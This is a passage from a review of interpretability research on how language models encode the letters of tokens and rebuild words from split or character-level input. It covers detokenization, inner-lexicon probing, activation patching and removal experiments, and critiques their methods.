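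English spelling conventions also give clues to a token's letters. Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, ignoring the tokenizer's merges, and trained a model on those. The probes reached 80.3% for pieces later in a word, where the preceding letters limit what can follow, but only 50.1% for opening pieces, no better than chance. This is odd, since opening pieces also limit what comes next. Meaning and word endings contributed too. For example, "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both letters and a sense of sliding. Accuracy fell by three to four points when Sato and Sasano kept words with a shared letter pair out of both training and test data.

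These results come from a small model, and Sato and Sasano couldn't exclude the influence of word lists or spelling rules in the training text. Still, the results weaken the inference that a model must have learned spelling because it was useful. If spelling is useful for prediction, supplying it in advance ought to help. Itzhak and Levy tested this by starting RoBERTa-Large with embeddings already trained to spell. From step 1,000 of about 16,000 onward, its validation loss stayed within 0.01 of an ordinary model's. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent gains on standard benchmarks from adding character information to embeddings, including benchmarks with no obvious connection to spelling. The two results may be compatible, because Itzhak and Levy changed only the starting values, which training could overwrite, and measured loss instead of benchmark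 accuracy.

### Where letters appear in the network

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed four models with about 7 billion parameters three solved examples, then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% perfectly. Probes on the embeddings recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time for the three models with large vocabularies, but were steadily less accurate on later letters.

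The researchers then probed the hidden state from which the model writes each letter. For instance, after a model spelling "token" had written "t o", they used the probe to predict "k" from the state at "o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped, and then rose sharply. In Llama 3, the rise came a little before the middle of the network. In three of the four models, the rise occurred in the layer that attended most to the token being spelled.

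Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the embeddings don't fully encode the letters and that later layers reconstruct them. The sharp rise in probe accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The letters of "token" can reach the position of "o" only through attention, so a probe at that position should improve once attention has moved them there, wherever the model stores them. A probe on the last layer must also score well if the model spells well, since the model uses that layer's state to choose the letter. The letters already written also make the next one easier to predict, because few words begin with "langua".

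Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern with direct questions about a word's letters. Probes at the answer position showed an early peak in readable spelling information, about a tenth of the way through the network. This peak was similar in models of every size, but a second rise in the later half was much stronger in larger models. For the last letter, probes recovered less information from the answer position than from the word's own tokens in Qwen3 0.6B, but more in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Larger models may therefore differ from smaller ones more in how well they retrieve spelling when asked than in how much of it they store. But the probes were linear, so the late layers might only be converting existing information into a form the probes can read.

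### When the skill appears in training

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained small transformers on 19 artificial text-editing tasks, 12 of which involved letters, such as deleting every "r" or writing words backwards. Apart from single characters, the vocabulary consisted of random strings of equal length, so neither meaning nor spelling conventions could help. Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed quickly. The climb came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens, and earlier in larger models. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and four-letter tokens, it came after 81,000 steps in a 150-million-parameter model and after 180,000 in a 45-million-parameter model. In a 10-million-parameter model, it had not come after 750,000 steps.

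Cosma and colleagues explain this through percolation, in which scattered connections suddenly join into one large network. Each fact about which letter a token contains connects that token to that letter, and the model can generalise once it has learned enough of these facts. The theory predicts a threshold proportional to the square root of vocabulary size times token length. When they rescaled the training curves for different vocabularies by this amount, the curves lined up.

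Some of the suddenness probably comes from the scoring, which accepts only perfect answers. Each sentence had 16 words, or 64 letters at four letters per word. A model that got each letter right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would copy 4% of such sentences perfectly, and at 99% it would copy 53%. Cosma and colleagues counter that, in earlier work, less strict measures began to rise at the same point. Sato and Sasano's probes, which give credit for each letter, show a gradual increase, from 61.4% at the first saved stage of training to 66.7% at the last. Letter information could build up steadily in the embeddings long before a model can use it to edit a whole sentence.

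### From letters back to the word

To read a non-canonical prompt, a model has to do the reverse of spelling and get from [c, a, t] to the word. This should often be easier than spelling, which takes every letter in the right order, because many words can be identified from most of their letters and the context. The two abilities could also develop separately. A model might learn what "c a t" means from texts in which people spell words out, without storing any letters in the embedding of [cat].

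In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used spelling tasks from the *CUTE* benchmark to test both directions in the same models. These were ordinary subword models that they had fine-tuned on instructions.

| Parameters | Word to letters | Letters to word |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 400 million | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| 700 million | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| 1 billion | 68.6% | 78.3% |
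| 3 billion | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Assembling a word from its letters was easier than spelling it out at every model size, although the difference almost disappeared in the largest model. The smallest model correctly spelled 99.1% of random strings such as "bdj", which are split into short tokens because few of them are in the vocabulary. The model could therefore do the task, and its trouble with real words came from longer tokens, whose letters it doesn't receive separately.

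Both abilities improved with model size, but so do most abilities, so this doesn't show that the two rely on the same knowledge. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether a model fails on the same words in both directions. The letters-to-word task is also an imperfect test of reading, because the letters had spaces between them, as they sometimes do in ordinary text, and the model had to write the word as well as recognise it. Researchers can study recognition separately by examining hidden states, which Yang and colleagues used to look for whole words in single-letter input.

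The other *CUTE* results suggest that a model that does well at one letter task won't necessarily do well at another. The 3-billion-parameter model spelled 81.8% of words correctly, but it inserted letters into a word correctly only 31.5% of the time and swapped two letters correctly only 18.0% of the time.

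## How a split word is put back together

If a network recognises [c, at, s] as "cats", it must combine the three tokens into one representation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the term "detokenization" for this process in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They found neurons that respond to words such as "Libertarian", which their tokenizer split into [Libert, arian]. Models need detokenization for ordinary text too, because canonical tokenization splits many rare words and names.

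In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) propose that detokenization draws on an inner lexicon, a set of word representations that a model can retrieve whether or not the word has its own token. They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They looked for the word's representation at its last piece, the first position with access to all the pieces.

### Telling words from non-words

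Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made non-words by shuffling tokens between them. Each token kept its usual position in a word, so "ing" still came at the end. They then classified each item as a word or non-word by comparing the hidden state at its last token with the four most similar states in a training set. In the first layers, accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing. It rose steeply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

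The signal depends on the word being complete, not merely on its pieces often occurring together. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%, even though the opening pieces of a real word also tend to occur together.

This doesn't establish that the network has a list of words, since it could instead be responding to how familiar the whole sequence is. The classifier's errors fit both explanations. The real words it took for non-words were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and the non-words it took for real words looked plausible, such as "nonwith".

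### Reading the word from its last piece

A harder test is whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia text, split each at random into two to five tokens, and ran the model on these pieces and the 100 tokens before them. They compared the hidden state at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. For example, if "cats" was split into [ca, ts], the state at "ts" should be closest to the embedding of "cats".

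The closest embedding was the right one for more than 80% of words at layer 15. The rate fell in later layers, probably because those layers prepare the prediction of the next token. For 93.2% of words, the match was right in at least one layer. The rates were only slightly lower without the surrounding text.

Misspelled words were harder. When the researchers swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the rate peaked at about 40%, and 66% of words matched in at least one layer. On coding problems, by contrast, typos hurt OLMo-2's performance less than split tokens did, though the typos affected fewer words.

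A word with no token of its own has no embedding to compare, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model express it in words. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state in place of the word. Llama 2 wrote the correct word 64% of the time when given states from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input. For 77.4% of words, it succeeded with the state from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the other 22.6% may be missing from the model's inner lexicon.

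A correct repetition shows that the last hidden state identifies the word, but that state could still contain a list of the pieces. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give some evidence against this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last piece of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the earlier tokens, and even on the current one, fell rapidly over the early layers, which didn't happen at other positions.

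Feucht and colleagues call the effect erasure and see it as a sign that the network replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. But the information can't have disappeared, because Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2 to write out all the pieces from states in its early layers. More likely, the information has taken a form that the probes can't detect, as one would expect if a representation of the word had replaced separate representations of its pieces.

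Erasure is a poor way to find individual words. Feucht and colleagues searched 500 Wikipedia articles for token sequences in which the inner tokens faded between layers 1 and 9 while the tokens just outside did not. In Llama 2, they found about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But the search found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. In Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names.

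Kaplan and colleagues also showed that Llama 2 can use the combined states as if they were tokens. They converted the states of multi-token words into new vocabulary entries, briefly training the conversion but leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% when the new entries were averages of the pieces' embeddings. In Arabic, accuracy was 53.2% with the combined states, 53.5% for the original model and 21.1% with the averages. The last hidden state therefore contains information that is missing from the average of the pieces' embeddings.

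### Gathering the pieces

In Kaplan and colleagues' account of detokenization, attention first brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP layers then retrieve the word.

The attention analysis measured how strongly the second token of 5,571 two-token words attended to the first. In layers 1 and 2, this attention was stronger than that of single-token words to the token before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it was weaker. This fits the idea that a word's last token takes in information from its earlier tokens in the first layers and then attends to them very little.

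To study the MLP stage, researchers gave the model words with typos and compared each MLP's output with the vocabulary's embeddings. The intended word tended to appear in an MLP's output a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. They then split words such as "eating" into [eat, ing] and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

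That drop is partly a result of the method, because the researchers removed the vectors that pointed towards the word's embedding and then checked whether the hidden state still pointed there. A test with capital cities avoids this by measuring the model's answers. Llama 2 named the capital 95% of the time when the country was a single token, and 88% when it was in two pieces. Removing random MLP outputs lowered the 88% to 74%, and removing the ones that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The random outputs came from other layers, though, so part of the difference could reflect how much those layers matter for recalling facts.

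In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found signs of the attention stage without running a model. They used the weights of GPT-2's first layer to calculate how strongly each attention head connects any two tokens. For the token "iens", head 7 gave its two highest scores in the vocabulary to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores separated common token pairs from others well (0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The position embeddings add a general preference for nearby tokens.

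The connection between "sap" and "iens" could come from canonical text, where those two tokens occur together but a non-canonical pair such as [t, he] does not. The weights of one layer also explain only part of the process. Kamoda and colleagues point out that single-token words need no detokenization, and say they haven't found what switches it off for those words.

### Splits that work and splits that fail

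Language models can put a word back together far more easily from some splits than from others. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used these differences to find out which parts of Llama 2 7B reassemble split words. They collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary and split each in two in every way the vocabulary allows. Most of their tests present the word without surrounding text.

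Their measure of success is canonicity, the cosine similarity between two hidden states:

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

Here h_split is the state at the last piece of the split word, and h_whole is the same model's state for the word as one token. Both come from the second-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the state to predict the next token. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

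When a split has high canonicity, the model is more likely to make the same prediction as it would after the intact word. The most probable next token was the same in 78% of cases for the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% for the lowest 20%. For example, [ad, vanced] gives almost the same predictions as "advanced", including "technology". But after [advance, d], the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

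Here are three more words, with the canonicity of each split and the model's most probable next token in brackets:

| Intact word | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| shown ("in") | [sh, own] 0.96 ("in") | [show, n] 0.29 ("ights") |
| median ("household") | [med, ian] 0.92 ("et") | [media, n] 0.26 ("ation") |
| cried ("out") | [c, ried] 0.92 ("out") | [cr, ied] 0.29 ("ie") |

The network has to assemble a split word at its last piece. A lone "d" or "n" provides very little information about which word it belongs to, whereas "vanced" almost identifies the word. This is why [advance, d] and [show, n] don't work, even though a person would probably find them easier to read than the splits that do. All these splits have a length ratio of 2, so the ratio alone can't predict how well a model will handle a particular word.

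### Swapping activations between words

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to locate the process. In activation patching, researchers save a vector from one run of a network, insert it at the same place in another run, and see how the result changes. If inserting a single vector makes the second run behave like the first, that vector carries the relevant information.

They chose pairs of splits that share one piece, such as [po, or], which works (canonicity 0.91), and [err, or], which doesn't (0.48). The procedure for this pair is:

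1. Run the model on [po, or] and save the output of one component at "or".
2. Run it on [err, or], but replace that component's output at "or" with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network run normally, and measure how similar the final state is to the state for "poor".

The result is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (patched similarity − similarity without patch) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity without patch)

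In each of the 6,409 pairs of this kind, both words end in the same piece, so any difference must come from the first piece and can reach the last one only through attention. Patching before Layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from 0) had no effect. Replacing one vector, the attention output of Layer 1, closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component, so an [err, or] run ended up about halfway to "poor".

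Two controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary patch would have the same effect. Patching in a vector from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. The researchers also tested pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to be merged into one word. On a measure that applies to both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words.

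The patch also changed the model's predictions. With the patch, the failed split gave the same most probable next token as the other word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5% without it. The successful split did so in 60.4% of cases.

In another 6,254 pairs, the first piece is the same and the last one differs. For example, [fo, lder] works (0.94) and [fo, od] doesn't (0.51). Here, patching the Layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because that output was already almost identical in both runs. Patching the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

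Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece to form the word. The evidence for attention's role is strong, but the [fo, lder] result alone doesn't show that the MLP combines the pieces, because an MLP that processed only "lder" would also pass on information about "lder" when patched. A useful control would be to insert the MLP output from [ho, lder] into the [fo, od] run. If the result still resembled "folder" rather than "holder", the combining must happen elsewhere. The pairs with different first pieces give the MLP claim some support, since patching the Layer 2 MLP closed 28% of the gap, so its output must also depend on the first piece.

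Attention sends a small signal, most of which comes from three heads in Layer 1. Together these heads close 39% of the gap, and head 27 alone closes 17%. Their output points only very slightly towards the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Attention therefore doesn't supply a complete representation of the word, but this weak alignment helps predict which splits will succeed.

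### Longer splits

Words split into more pieces take more layers to put back together, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, in pairs that differ only in the first piece. Patching closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words, and Layer 6 for six-piece words. Layer 6 is still in the first fifth of the network.

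The middle pieces help pass information from the first piece to the last. The researchers ran a successful split but replaced the hidden states at the middle pieces with those from the failed run. The middle pieces are the same in both runs, so the swap changes only what these positions have picked up from the first piece. Canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, which shifted about one layer later with each step along the word.

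Replacing all the middle states at once did more damage than the total from replacing them one at a time. The positions can evidently partly compensate for each other, which may explain why extra pieces require so little extra depth.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both the attention stage and the MLP stage in all of them. The number of layers varied with positional encoding, which is how a model tracks the order of its tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position before attention compares them, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Models with learned absolute positions add a separate trained vector for each position to the token's embedding.

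The table gives the first layer at which patching closes 80% of the gap:

| Positional encoding | Models | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 (BLOOM) | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | Layers 5 to 10 | Layers 11 to 17 |

Size doesn't explain the difference, since both large groups include models with about one billion and about six billion parameters. The tokenizer is harder to rule out. All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. But GPT-J needs just one layer, while GPT-Neo, which has the same tokenizer and training data but learned positions, needs five. This supports positional encoding as the cause, but the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size.

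Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with learned positions must first work out which token comes just before the current one, while a model with rotary encoding has this information immediately. They haven't tested this idea, and Kamoda and colleagues' analysis fits it poorly because the first layer of a small GPT-2 already favours nearby tokens. Perhaps that preference is too broad to pick out the preceding token.

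### Predicting failure from an early layer

If the outcome depends on the early layers, their hidden states should predict it. Busigin and Pinter averaged the Layer 2 hidden states of splits in the highest fifth of canonicity (successful) and, separately, those in the lowest fifth (failed). They then scored other splits by how far their states lay along the line from the failed average to the successful one. A successful split scored higher than a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in Wikipedia sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

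A line fitted on isolated words still reached 91% on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, results ranged from 76% to 94% for isolated words and from 86% to 99% for words in sentences.

These figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. As in Acharya and colleagues' spelling test, training and test words could share pieces, so a probe could do well just by learning that splits ending in a lone "d" usually fail. This shortcut probably doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy, which rises over the first layers even though the identity of the last piece is available from the start. Testing on last pieces that never occur in the training set would show how much the shortcut contributes.

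### Stored words or composed words

Kaplan and colleagues say that the MLP layers retrieve words. Busigin and Pinter reject this if retrieval means looking up each word as a discrete entry that the network either finds or doesn't. They multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden step, so the MLP must compose the word through a continuous transformation.

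This test can't distinguish a discrete lookup from a continuous transformation, because it changes the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it. Even if the MLP had retrieved a stored vector for "table", adding half of that vector would move the hidden state part of the way towards "table", and the curve would be just as smooth. Scaling the attention signal that goes into the MLP would be more informative. A discrete lookup should then switch abruptly from one word to another, while a continuous transformation should pass through states in between.

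Kaplan and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness. An MLP output that resembles a word's embedding shows that the MLP produced the word, but not that it had stored it. They also describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to form each word and may hold a word in more than one layer. This already differs somewhat from a dictionary, so the two accounts are closer than their wording suggests.

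Busigin and Pinter found that detokenization is mostly complete by Layer 2, but Kaplan and colleagues could read most words from the hidden state only much later. These findings are compatible because the methods test for different things. Patching shows when a state contains enough information for the rest of the network to finish reconstructing the word, whereas the comparison with embeddings succeeds only when the state itself resembles the embedding of the word's token.

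The results of removing MLPs are harder to reconcile. When Busigin and Pinter switched off any single MLP after Layer 3, canonicity stayed above 0.93. Kaplan and colleagues removed only one or two MLP outputs per word, and the model's knowledge of capitals dropped by more than half. They chose the outputs separately for each word, so they may have removed the ones that mattered most. Later MLPs may also add knowledge about a country, such as its capital, and losing that knowledge may barely change canonicity near the end of the network.

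In 2023, a Google DeepMind team studied how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the right sport, and also found evidence against a simple lookup. Cutting the connections between successive MLP layers hurt performance, so the process takes several steps, and different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. Both results count against single neurons that each detect a combination such as "Michael" plus "Jordan" and output everything known about that person. The team also considered whether early MLPs turn each combination of tokens into a distinctive code that later MLPs look up. The early layers already contained some information about the sport, which rules out the strong form of this idea, but a weaker form remains possible.

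The inner lexicon seems to contain parts of words as well as complete ones. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to every piece of a word instead of just the last. For "Layla", tokenized as [L, ay, la], they could read "Lay" at the second piece after the first layer and "Layla" at the third piece after the fifth. They saw this gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati, and concluded that the lexicon is compositional. Combining the pieces as they arrive makes sense, because a network that processes text from left to right has no access at "ay" to the later tokens that would show whether the word is over.

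The answer may also differ between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately, added their vectors, and tested whether one rotation, shared by all words, would match the sums to the vectors of the intact words. This worked well for Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, moderately for Falcon and Qwen2.5, and hardly at all for two Llama 3 models beyond the embeddings. The base versions fell into the same three groups. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models either combine pieces in a non-linear way or memorise words. But when both pieces went through the model together, the sums also matched well in Llama's middle layers. The differences may reflect how each model arranges its vectors more than whether it stores words.

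Developers can also add a real lookup table to a model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers waste their early layers on rebuilding common multi-token phrases. Their module, Engram, stores a trained vector for short sequences of tokens and adds it to the hidden state. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 3.7 points higher on ARC-Challenge than a model without it that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. This shows that a table can take over part of the early layers' work, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers contain one.

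Engram also illustrates a problem with lookup as an explanation of how models handle non-canonical tokenizations. Its table is indexed by token sequence, so an unfamiliar split of a common word would retrieve an entry that was never trained for that split. Kaplan and colleagues recovered 93.2% of randomly split words, so whatever Llama 2 does must work for many different splits of the same word.

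Testing models on made-up words could distinguish storage from composition better than any of these experiments. If a model could repeat a made-up word from a single hidden state as reliably as a real word, it wouldn't need a stored entry to build such a state. If it failed on made-up words but succeeded on real words of the same length, storage would be the better explanation.

### Words without a token of their own

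Canonicity uses the model's vector for the intact word as its standard. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a network could represent a split word differently and still use it correctly. Canonicity would then count a success as a partial failure. The 24% agreement in the lowest fifth of splits is a hint that this may happen, although some words would have the same likely continuation anyway.

The measure also restricts the study to words that exist as single tokens. These are mostly common words that appeared intact many times in the model's training data. Detokenization matters most in practice for the rare words and names that canonical tokenization routinely splits, but these have no single-token vector to compare against.

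Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, avoided this problem by using human ratings of how closely the two words in each of 6,607 pairs were related. Oskin checked how well the similarity of a model's vectors for the two words predicted those ratings. For single-token words, the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.63 in Mistral 7B and 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B. For multi-token words, they gave only 0.15 and 0.06, but the hidden state at the last token after five or six layers gave 0.59 and 0.51, nearly as high as for single-token words.

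Reversing the order of the pieces gave a vector with a similarity of only 0.21 to the normal one, so the network wasn't just adding up a set of tokens. Disabling the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 also did serious damage. The network therefore seems to reassemble naturally split words in the same part as artificially split ones, using the same kind of component. But Oskin didn't patch individual components between words, so it's unclear whether attention and the MLP divide the work in the same way.

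Busigin and Pinter's longest splits had six pieces, so their results don't cover long words in character-level input.

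## How words are recovered from single letters

In character-level input, "photosynthesis" is fourteen tokens, more than twice as many as in the longest splits that Busigin and Pinter tested. A model given a whole question in this form might rebuild the words and then answer as usual, or it might get the answer from the letters without forming words. Yang and colleagues investigated this in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that the models do rebuild words, and that their accuracy on character-level input depends on doing so.

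### The word recovery score

Their main measure is the word recovery score, the share of a text's canonical tokens that they can decode from the hidden states when the model has received only single characters. At each position, they multiply the hidden state by the table of token embeddings (the input embedding matrix). This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they put the top five into a pool. If C is the collection of canonical tokens in the text, the pool P and the recovery score R at layer ℓ are

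P(ℓ) = all tokens that are in the top five at any position

R(ℓ) = (number of tokens in C that are also in P(ℓ)) / (number of tokens in C)

Suppose the text is "the cat sat", with the canonical tokens "the", "cat" and "sat". The model receives eleven single characters, including the two spaces. In a hypothetical layer, the top five tokens at the "e" of "the" include "the", and those at the "t" of "cat" include "cat". At the last letter of "sat", the top five are "t", "at", "set", "sit" and "st". If "sat" isn't in the top five anywhere else, the score is 2/3.

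The logit lens, a more common way to decode hidden states, uses the output matrix, which converts the model's last hidden state into predictions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found that this method is unreliable in the early layers, where a model would have to assemble words. Early hidden states are still close to the input embeddings, so the input matrix is a sensible choice for decoding them.

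Despite its name, the score counts tokens, not words. For "dictionaries", GPT-2 would get the full score for recovering the two fragments [diction, aries]. If it went directly from the letters to a representation of the whole word, it could score zero. The match must also be exact, so "Cat" or "cats" in the top five doesn't count as "cat". The model can therefore recognise words that the score doesn't count.

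### How much the models recover

All three models recovered many canonical tokens on all four sets of questions, but at different depths. Gemma's score rose steeply in the early layers and then levelled off. Llama's rose in two stages, and Qwen's rose more gradually than Gemma's.

Longer tokens were generally harder to recover. These are the highest scores that each model reached in any layer:

| Length of canonical token | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
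|---|---|---|---|
| 2 characters | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| 3 characters | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 4 characters | 91% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 or more characters | 82% | 39% | 72% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that long tokens are harder to recover because the model has to gather information from more positions. This explanation fits the results for Qwen and Llama well, but Gemma did about as well on tokens of five or more characters as on tokens of two.

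They repeated the measurement with random segmentation, splitting each canonical token into random pieces from the vocabulary. The curves had a similar shape, and the differences between the models remained. Recovery is therefore not limited to single letters, although the random pieces should make the task easier because some preserve several letters of the word in order.

### Words in the wrong place

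Pooling the tokens from all positions inflates the score. Common words could turn up at unrelated positions, and the model could predict a word later in the sentence before processing any of its letters. If a word occurs three times, recovering it once could also be enough to count all three. Chance matches would add very little, because a question of 100 characters puts at most 500 different tokens in the pool, which is under 0.4% of Llama's vocabulary.

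Yang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version, in which a token counts only if it is in the top five at one of its own letters. In the example above, finding "sat" at the "a" of "cat" would raise the original score to 3/3 but leave the stricter one at 2/3. The stricter scores were slightly lower, but the order of the models and question sets and the general shape of the curves stayed the same. Misplaced words evidently account for little of the result.

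Under the stricter version, a word still counts if it is decoded at its first letter. After "the capital of F", a model could guess "France" from the context. Decoding only at the last letter, as Kaplan and colleagues did with the last piece of a split word, would reduce this problem, though context could still help the model guess.

The choice of five tokens per position matters less. Yang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20 in Gemma. Larger values gave higher scores, but recovery began and levelled off in about the same layers.

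### Subtracting the recovered word

A model does not necessarily use the information that researchers can decode from its hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, an early transformer from Google. A probe trained on BERT's hidden states was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing information about parts of speech lowered that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. The probe had worked well for both kinds of information, so researchers could tell which kind mattered only by removing each one.

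Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to recovered words. At the letters that make up a recovered token, they subtract that token's direction from the hidden state, starting at a chosen layer, and then check the model's answers. With h for the hidden state and u for the token's vector, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Accuracy fell substantially when the subtraction began in an early layer, but much less when it began in a late one. This suggests that the models use the recovered words and have already passed on most of the information they need from those words by the later layers. This test measures the model's answers, whereas one of Kaplan and colleagues' removal tests measures whether researchers can still read the removed word.

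*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts removal with activation patching. Patching, which Busigin and Pinter used in their experiments, tests whether inserted information is enough to produce a behaviour. Removal by subtraction tests whether the model needs the word to answer a question.

As printed, the formula completely removes the component of h along u only if u has length 1. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), as intended. If u is (0.5, 0), which points the same way, the result is (2.25, 4), so three quarters of the component remains. If u is (2, 0), the result is (−9, 4), so the component has changed sign and tripled in size. Token vectors don't normally all have length 1, so the researchers presumably rescaled them first. Otherwise the operation would have removed too little of some words and badly distorted the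 hidden states of others.

### The missing control

Changing a hidden state can damage a model regardless of what the change removes, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions from BERT. For parts of speech, accuracy was 89.7% after the random removal and 61.9% after the targeted removal, which means most of the damage came from losing part-of-speech information.

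The control can also overturn a result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties. With the original removal method, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three. For one property, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7% when they removed the information, but to 4.7% when they removed 779 random directions.

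Yang and colleagues do not seem to have run such a control for the subtraction. Their comparison of early and late starting layers only partly makes up for this. It shows that subtracting these directions doesn't always ruin the model, but damage done early also has more layers to spread through.

A random direction would probably be too weak a control. Yang and colleagues subtract only one direction for each recovered token, whereas the removal method in the BERT experiments took out hundreds. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used a more precise method that needed only 41 directions, removing 41 random ones left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.0%. In a model whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions, a single random direction would on average account for less than a thousandth of the hidden state's squared length. The recovered token's direction accounts for much more, because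 the researchers chose it for its high score. A fairer control would subtract either a random vector of the same size as the part the real subtraction removes, or the direction of another token in the top five.

Qwen's result is also harder to interpret because the subtraction uses the output matrix, while the recovery score uses the input matrix. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that Llama 3.2 3B and all Gemma models use one matrix for both purposes, so the difference doesn't matter for them. But *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists separate matrices for the 7B model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors are nearly at right angles. Subtracting one would therefore leave most of the other. Qwen's loss of accuracy may still come from losing the word, since the model could represent it in both directions,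 but the loss doesn't show that Qwen uses the representation that the score detected.

### Blocking attention within words

The second intervention blocked attention among the characters of each canonical token to prevent the model from combining them. The letters of "cat" could no longer attend to one another, but they could still attend to earlier words, and later words could attend to them.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* and called it attention knockout. They gave models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last position from attending to the company's name. To do this, they set the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights exactly zero. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability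 of the model's original answer by up to 60%.

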